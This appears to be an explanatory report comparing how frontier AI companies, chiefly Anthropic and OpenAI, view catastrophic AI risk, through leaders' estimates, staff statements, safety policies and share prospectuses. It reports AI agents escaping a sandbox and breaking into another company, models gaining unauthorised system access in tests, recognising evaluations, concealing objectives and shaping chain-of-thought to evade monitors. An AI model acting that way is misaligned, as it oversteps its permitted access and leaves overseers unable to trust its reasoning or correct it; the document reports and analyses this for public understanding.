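# How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI Differ in Their Views of Catastrophic AI Risk

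## What is being compared, and what counts as evidence of a risk view

The five Western companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known in the field as frontier AI companies, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders and researchers have said publicly, sometimes bluntly, whether they think such models could one day kill large numbers of people, and they disagree. Quotations alone are not enough to compare their views, because the speakers rarely answer the same question and most have a financial stake in the answer.

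### The companies and the terms

OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but Altman has since signalled that it would not go ahead while safety problems mounted, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and they started Anthropic in 2021. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a figure from Wilcox (2026), *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to Anthropic.

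Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google bought it as a start-up, and co-founder Demis Hassabis still leads it. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money only from AI, whereas Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising and SpaceX also launches rockets. This difference matters when judging who gains from frightening the public.

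Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk in which the harm ends humanity or permanently disempowers it. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to such outcomes: people use powerful AI as a weapon, or people lose control of it. Loss of control means that nobody can correct or stop an AI system any longer. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into another company that summer. This was an alarming failure of containment, but not loss of control in this sense, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. Axios cites the 2026 International AI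 Safety Report for the view that present systems cannot cause loss of control.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It might arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, and this is also part of the worry. Safety staff are employees who work on alignment, testing for dangerous capabilities or related safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

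### Why two p(doom) figures can rarely be subtracted

People often gauge how worried someone is by asking for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI leading to disaster. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King lists three more readings and about ten others. The three are the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the first superintelligence appears, if one ever does.

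Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to compare when they refer to different outcomes, even within one company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post that CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes in full. These figures don't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. Every future in which AI has killed everyone by 2036 is also one in which things went really badly, so any consistent person must give Amodei's outcome at least as high a probability as Hubinger's, and one person could hold both estimates. Axios also reports Musk's estimate of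 around 20% without a date or a defined outcome, which makes it even harder to compare.

Hidden conditions do as much damage as vague outcomes. Suppose, to keep it simple, that only superintelligence could kill everyone. Then

P(doom this decade) = P(superintelligence this decade) × P(doom, given superintelligence).

Two researchers can both report a p(doom) of 10% while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one is sure that superintelligence will arrive within ten years and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing us. The other thinks it has only a 20% chance of arriving in that time, but a 50% chance of killing us if it does. If superintelligence arrived next spring, the first researcher's estimate would stay at 10% and the second's would rise to 50%.

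Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes a similar complaint in a thread reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wants estimates conditional on what people do, because a low number from someone who expects governments to step in is no argument against governments stepping in. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

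The figures also change in the retelling. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", after telling his interviewer that he hated the term p(doom). Axios explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity. According to a post that Windows Central reproduced, the interviewer asked whether AI "ends in disaster", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* referred to a "society-ending disaster". By October 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gave his figure as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei assigned the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling future. He was probably giving a rough split between good and bad, and it would be a mistake to read it as an extinction forecast.

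Hubinger's date was also misreported. His decade runs to 2036, but the L.A. Times' summary of his claim has "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has "by 2030". The error probably comes from the resignation post Hubinger was endorsing, by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", but he was describing what the people building AI believe *could* happen, and he gave no probability.

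Probability estimates can be compared directly when everyone answers the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which researchers estimated the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them put it at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Those gaps reflect large, real disagreements. Most public statements from the five companies came from interviews and posts, which either posed different questions or posed none.

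Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no validated model or method lies behind any of these numbers, so policymakers who rely on them mistake intuition for measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has himself offered 10% to 20%, similarly told CNN that people who give such estimates are reporting a gut feeling. This seems right, and it matters a great deal to anyone setting policy by the numbers. It matters less for comparing companies, because the comparison is about those gut feelings. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at "more than 10%" and someone who calls the idea hysterical hold different views, even if neither could justify a precise number.

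### Leaders, safety staff and the company's own record

A headline saying "Anthropic believes" may be based on a remark Amodei made in a public talk, a safety researcher's post, or a statement the company's lawyers approved. These kinds of evidence need to be considered separately.

Leaders speak for themselves, but their audience includes investors, customers and regulators. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and "express fear privately". If he is right, leaders' public statements understate their worry, though outsiders cannot check what he heard in private.

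Safety staff have fewer people to placate and know the technical problem better. But the public hears only from those who choose to post, and the silence of the rest could mean calm, caution or a confidentiality agreement. Journalists are also imprecise about who counts as safety staff. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he can compare the two companies from experience, though he wasn't on the safety staff of either. He wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well and raced anyway.

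The company's own record consists of its publications (safety frameworks, risk assessments, share prospectuses) and its conduct (which models it releases or holds back, what it spends on safety, which laws it fights). Conduct is harder to fake than a quotation because it costs money, but it is also harder to interpret. A company that races ahead may think the danger is small. It may also think the danger is large but its rivals would be worse, which is how Coxon describes Anthropic.

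Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 shows how much a company's published assessment and a statement by its staff can appear to differ. In August the company published an assessment that put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models at "low", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* recounts. In September its alignment lead, Hubinger, gave his odds of human extinction and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Either statement alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the company. Much of the conflict is only apparent, because the assessment covered a limited set of dangers from the company's models and Hubinger was talking about the coming decade. He wrote in a follow-up, which Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports, that he too considers the risk from present models low and fears superintelligence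 arising from recursive self-improvement. Some of the conflict remains, since the company also said in August that it was less confident in its assessment than before.

Anthropic later warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* counts about 80 of 261 pages on risks in the version that circulated in September, against about 38 of 277 in the SpaceX prospectus. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. The wording is remarkable, but the length is weak evidence because American companies list every danger they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one that they left out. Meta also went public in 2012, long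 before the current concern about AI risk, and the second-longest risk section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers.

### What a company gains by warning, and by reassuring

The lawyers' caution is one of several pressures on what companies say about risk, and many critics think the main one is the desire to sell products. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful, though such a warning can still be true. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column from April 2026, traces the habit back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and later released it, drawing mostly curiosity. The column places Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model in the same tradition, but concedes that the evidence on Mythos, which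 had found unknown security flaws in several operating systems, is unsettling.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made another version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry bending the rules to its own advantage. Here the advantage would come from the cost of mandatory testing, which a trillion-dollar company can afford and a start-up perhaps cannot. Wilcox adds that Anthropic keeps its models closed, so it stands to gain if lawmakers grow suspicious of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

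In 2026, Hubinger's post came only weeks before the share sale, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took it for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

Companies can also benefit from reassuring people. Lawmakers who think a product might kill everyone will want to regulate it. Obsolete's December 2024 essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Investors can also become alarmed. One analyst told the L.A. Times that misbehaving models gave ordinary shareholders "every reason to question" Anthropic's path.

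Obsolete's main reply to the charge that talk of extinction is marketing is that few leaders of the largest technology companies engage in it. If such talk served those companies' interests, their chief executives should be its loudest promoters. When the essay appeared, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and among their leaders only Musk had said outright that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, talked about regulation instead.

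This is a good answer to the claim that Big Tech invented the extinction story, but a weaker one to the narrower suspicion about Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon have a great deal to lose from public alarm, while a young company with one product needs to stand out and might benefit from alarm that hurts its larger rivals. Obsolete responds that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using fear to sell their products. That was true in 2024, but the argument is much weaker now because Amodei was calling for an industry-wide slowdown in the same weeks that his company was preparing to sell shares.

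The essay's evidence of sincerity comes from one unnamed employee, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found the concern usually genuine. This is weak evidence. The head count also doesn't show that the reassuring executives, who have a more ordinary motive for insincerity, mean what they say. The most informative statements are those made against the speaker's interests or before there was money in making them. Coxon gave up his job, although Wilcox points out that a communications firm was soon seeking interviews for him. By the same test, a safety researcher who calls the danger small deserves some extra credit, because he is playing down the importance of his own work. None of this settles whether anyone is right, since people can sincerely believe a bad guess.

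### The single-bloc claim

The single-bloc claim is that safety staff at all frontier AI companies can be treated as one group that is optimistic about risk. The claim is wrong if worried and unworried people have sorted themselves into different companies, or if safety staff within a single company disagree too much to count as a group.

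## Anthropic: high concern among leaders and safety staff

Several of Anthropic's safety staff and its chief executive have publicly said they are pessimistic about AI risk, whereas the single-bloc claim implies that the safety staff would be optimistic. Why people with these views keep building the technology, and whether their reason is a good one, needs more explanation.

### Amodei's estimates since 2023

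In July 2023 an interviewer asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. According to Fortune (2023), he replied, "My guess is that things will go really well," but said there was "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He advised people not to "freak out about" existential risk, which he placed at the far end of AI's exponential growth.

Amodei's wider range of 10% to 25% also dates from 2023, according to a table on the website EA Crux Project. According to CryptoRank, his estimate covered both AI systems malfunctioning and people, organisations or states misusing them. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of this range, and Axios noted that he had used the same number before.

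His estimates hardly changed over two years in which AI improved a great deal. This may be because he already expected rapid progress, as Anthropic said it did in early 2023, and so had no reason to become more worried when it came. He may also have simply settled on 25% as his answer to a question he dislikes.

His tone did change. In January 2026 he wrote in a 38-page essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's central thought experiment, in which 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei thought a competent security official might call this the most serious threat to a nation in a century. He still distanced himself from "doomerism", which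 he believed had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language. By September 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### The three cases Anthropic planned for

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons for worry. The technical reason is that people may be unable to check the work of a system more capable than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The social reason is that rapid progress could disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, and push companies and governments to race each other, which would make careful work harder.

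Anthropic described a range of possible difficulty for alignment, from very easy to impossible, and divided it into three cases. It did not claim to know which case was correct.

In the optimistic case, the safety methods available in 2023 are already largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Another is Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, which replaces much of that feedback with a written list of principles. Catastrophic safety failures are then very unlikely, and the main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic's work would matter less, though it would help useful applications arrive sooner, and the company might turn to advising policymakers.

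In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would have to identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful models and persuade others to adopt those methods. If the problem was towards the harder end, the company thought its best hope might be mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the computations inside a model do.

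In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods fail, and to "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If controlling such a system were extremely hard but not impossible, the company might instead work to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

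Anthropic attached no probabilities to these cases, but it adopted a rule of always acting as though it might be in a pessimistic case until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. This rule is demanding, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Anthropic chose such caution because the worst cases might look like the best ones "up until very powerful AI systems are created". A model that has no tendency to deceive people may behave exactly like one that is too weak to get away with deception.

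### Coxon resigns, and two colleagues agree with him

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by International Business Times.

He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than many at OpenAI but raced anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble". The next day he told The New York Times that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", and that incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face had added to his worry. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies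 about a doomsday* reprints the interview.

By Coxon's account, the two companies behave much the same, but their people differ in what they understand. If he is right, anyone who judged the companies' beliefs by their behaviour alone would miss this difference. His comparison is one man's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for less than a year.

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply posted the same day. He agreed with Coxon and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and people don't usually volunteer such things about their own projects.

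Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check), then posted his own thread. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within the next few years. Axios quotes his statement that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

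Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Marks thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also thought that researchers could not yet align AI systems reliably, and that their current techniques could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

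Marks's remark about seniority was about AI developers in general, and he cited no survey. If senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than their juniors, there are at least two possible reasons. They may see more of the unreleased models and be worried by what they see, or they may have joined early because they were already worried and become senior since. Only the first would give an outsider a new reason to worry. Either way, a cynic would expect the opposite pattern, since senior staff presumably own more shares and have more to lose from a public scare.

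Some employees welcomed Coxon's post. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a company chat that The New York Times saw. Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. The employees were writing to colleagues, so their messages are hard to explain as marketing. But two messages aren't enough to tell how many people at the company agree.

Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In a statement on 9 September, it said it regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities and favoured a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace its releases together. It neither endorsed nor disputed Hubinger's number.

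### Low risk today and high risk within a decade

Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low, as does Anthropic in its August assessment. According to International Business Times, the dangers that the company rated included its models becoming misaligned in a way that let them exploit a powerful organisation's systems, and highly capable AI carrying out automated research leading to "catastrophic harm initiated by the AI".

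This rating is compatible with Hubinger's forecast, which is about later systems. As a hypothetical example, someone might think that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying these gives a 12% risk, and the calculation doesn't include any danger from today's Claude.

A low risk rating for present models is reassuring about the future only if safety carries over from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic's own 2023 plan gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the worst cases may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, we should expect a low rating in both cases, and we can infer little from it about which one we're in.

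The rating may also become harder to rely on. Anthropic has told investors that its models may recognise when someone is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Nolan reports a similar admission that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. In August, the company said it was less confident in its low rating than before and reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research. Hubinger expects the dangerous systems to arrive through such acceleration. His two judgments are consistent, but the first could soon stop being true.

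### The pledge to pause, and what replaced it

In its 2023 plan, Anthropic said it intended to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. This commitment became the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, the policy as of 2025 committed Anthropic to pausing training or deployment if a model reached a set capability threshold before adequate safeguards were in place.

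Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, says Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others move ahead quickly.

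This shows that Anthropic was less willing to accept the disadvantages of acting alone on its concerns, not that it had become less concerned. Kaplan's reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Perhaps it had hoped that they would make equally strict promises and keep them. Anthropic gave up an advance promise to pause that others could hold it to. Nolan reports that it still took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions its models had taken during cybersecurity tests.

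The share prospectus is the other important company document of 2026. Reuters reviewed a draft in late September, and Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. The public version is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges, in a passage Nolan quotes, that this concern exists "within our organization".

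Much of the rest is too specific to be standard legal caution. Anthropic wrote that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Its models now write a large share of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

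Some readers nevertheless thought the filing made too little of the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is himself very worried about AI, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. If so, the filing is poor evidence for the theory that Anthropic uses fear to sell itself, since it had more than 90 pages and gave very little of that space to extinction.

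Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless. He concludes too that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger named recursive self-improvement as the source of his fear.

Less than a month later, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger. In a message on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. The company would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.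 But unlike the old policy, it included no threshold at which Anthropic would stop, so an outsider would find it difficult to show that he had broken it. Investors don't seem to have expected the promise to cost them much, as the shares rose by more than 34% that day.

### "Better us than others"

Anthropic describes building AI, despite fears that the technology could kill everyone, as a "calculated bet", according to a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes as the company's own. Its reasoning is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for companies that care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to companies that care less.

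The argument assumes that others will build powerful AI even if Anthropic doesn't, that Anthropic will build it more carefully than they would, that this care can only do good if Anthropic is at the frontier, and that Anthropic's participation doesn't make the race dangerous enough to cancel out the benefit.

A small calculation shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic builds superintelligence first, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the risk if a rival gets there first. Then

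risk with Anthropic in the race = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose the risk would be 30% if Anthropic stayed out. If it takes part, it has a one-in-three chance of being first, and its greater care lowers the risk in that case to 20%. If the rivals' risk stays at 30%, the total falls to about 27%. But if the extra competition makes rivals hurry and their risk rises to 35%, the total is 30% again. The total would be even lower than 27% if rivals copied Anthropic's safety research and their risk fell.

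These numbers are made up, but they show that Anthropic can be much more careful than its rivals and still achieve nothing by joining the race. They also show that the bet depends on which of the company's three cases is true. Who builds superintelligence first makes much difference only in the intermediate case. In the optimistic case almost anyone could build it safely, and in the pessimistic case nobody could, however careful.

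The premise that others will build it anyway is hard to deny for any single company. Several American companies are close to the frontier, and The New York Times notes that Chinese start-ups have competitive models too. Coxon can accept the premise and still object that the people who cite it are also doing the building. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. If each company races because the others are racing, the building would continue if one of them stopped, but not if they all did. This is a good argument for a joint slowdown, which Anthropic says it wants, but it doesn't settle what a company should do until there is one.

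There is evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and some of that caution has been costly. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The refusal is better evidence of how Anthropic handles misuse than of how it would handle a system it could not control.

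However, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in the same month. It also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, and about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, Business Standard reports. That share looks small beside a one-in-ten chance of extinction, though some safety work needs people more than chips. In his comparison, Coxon granted that people at Anthropic understand the danger better, but in the calculation above, that understanding makes no difference unless it changes what the company does under pressure. Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going.

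Anthropic's case for working at the frontier is stronger. In its 2023 plan, it argued that some dangers may appear only in models close to human level, and that some safety methods can't be tried on small ones. Both claims seem plausible, and they justify having access to very capable models, but they don't obviously justify trying to be first. In 2022 Anthropic kept Claude for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. By 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

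Whether Anthropic makes the race more dangerous is the hardest premise to test, because nobody can observe a world without the company. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems. That is hard to reconcile with a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, and the "better us" argument looks weakest here. Anthropic could reply that its rivals are attempting the same thing. That may well be true, but the reply again depends on the premise that others will do it anyway.

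Coxon had another objection, which would stand even with better numbers. He wrote that a gamble of this kind "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat software its staff use. Even if Anthropic's participation lowers the risk, the people who would die if the bet failed have not agreed to it. Selling shares to the public doesn't change this much. Mowshowitz finds that the founders will keep control of the company through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust Anthropic set up to help govern it.

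## OpenAI: changing statements at the top and divided staff

Amodei's estimate of the danger has barely changed since 2023. Sam Altman's public position has been less consistent, shifting from alarm to reassurance and then partly back toward alarm. OpenAI's researchers disagree about how worried to be and what to do about the danger.

### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* he argued for regulation, although he expected superhuman machines to be decades away. OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no AI company to promote.

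He co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. In an interview soon afterward, excerpted on the Future of Life Institute's website, he offered a reason for hope, saying that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people keep the worst in check. He said the bad case was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything that could oppose it. His argument addresses misuse better than loss of control, because having many AIs helps only if people can trust most of them.

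In May 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They raised the possibility of existential risk, and their proposals included an agreed limit on how much the most capable systems could improve each year. OpenAI's leaders were therefore publicly discussing a slower pace of AI development three years before the events of 2026.

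Altman's 2025 essays were more reassuring. In "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and suggested that in the most important ways life in the 2030s might not be wildly different. He still listed solving the alignment problem as the first thing to do, but he now treated it as a step towards abundance, whereas in 2015 the danger of AI had been his reason for writing.

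In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment it had built for them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities. His 2015 essay could have supported a broader reason for slowing down.

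The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that around the start of September he told Bloomberg TV the industry hadn't done enough to communicate AI's benefits. Days later he reposted a stark warning by his chief scientist and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Later that month he backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

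These statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Someone can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, expect it to go well anyway, and want a slower pace to improve the odds. Altman stressed different points from year to year, but those changes in emphasis don't show how likely he thinks the worst case is.

### Pachocki's essay on recursive self-improvement

The warning Altman reposted is much more specific than anything he has written himself. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

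Pachocki's argument starts from how developers make these systems. They repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and don't fully understand the result. He distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do the task set for it, from value alignment, where it acts decently even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment worries him more in the long run because, as models become more capable, they meet situations less like their training, and developers can't be sure that the values they taught will carry over.

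Pachocki describes two ways to teach a model values, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, usually with another AI as the judge. This can work very well on average, but it depends on whether the training covered the right situations. Developers can also build on the well-behaved characters in the text a model first learns from. But if they then train the model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

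Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on checking what its models are thinking. Its reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If developers reward only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. OpenAI hid these steps from users when it released its first reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would later have reason to train the model to make them more presentable.

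Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes researchers can fix some of these problems, partly by giving monitors direct access to a model's internal activity, but he expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

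This statement is more useful than a p(doom) in one respect, because researchers can measure how often a monitor catches bad behaviour and whether that rate is falling. But Pachocki gave no probability of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger.

Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he did not think greatly accelerating such research was right for the field as a whole. This reasoning is very close to Anthropic's and has the same weakness.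 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day as his essay, repeated the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher.

Pachocki thinks the best reason to train smarter models quickly is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend it against other people's AI, which will attack computer systems and perhaps help to design pathogens. This is a serious argument for using existing models to fix security flaws now, but a weaker one for building much smarter models. An AI defender has to be aligned to be of any use, and Pachocki himself thinks nobody can yet guarantee this. The need for stronger defenders would also grow more slowly if everyone slowed down together. He seems to see the difficulty, as he warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

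### Christiano's warning on joining the board

Three days after Pachocki's essay, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

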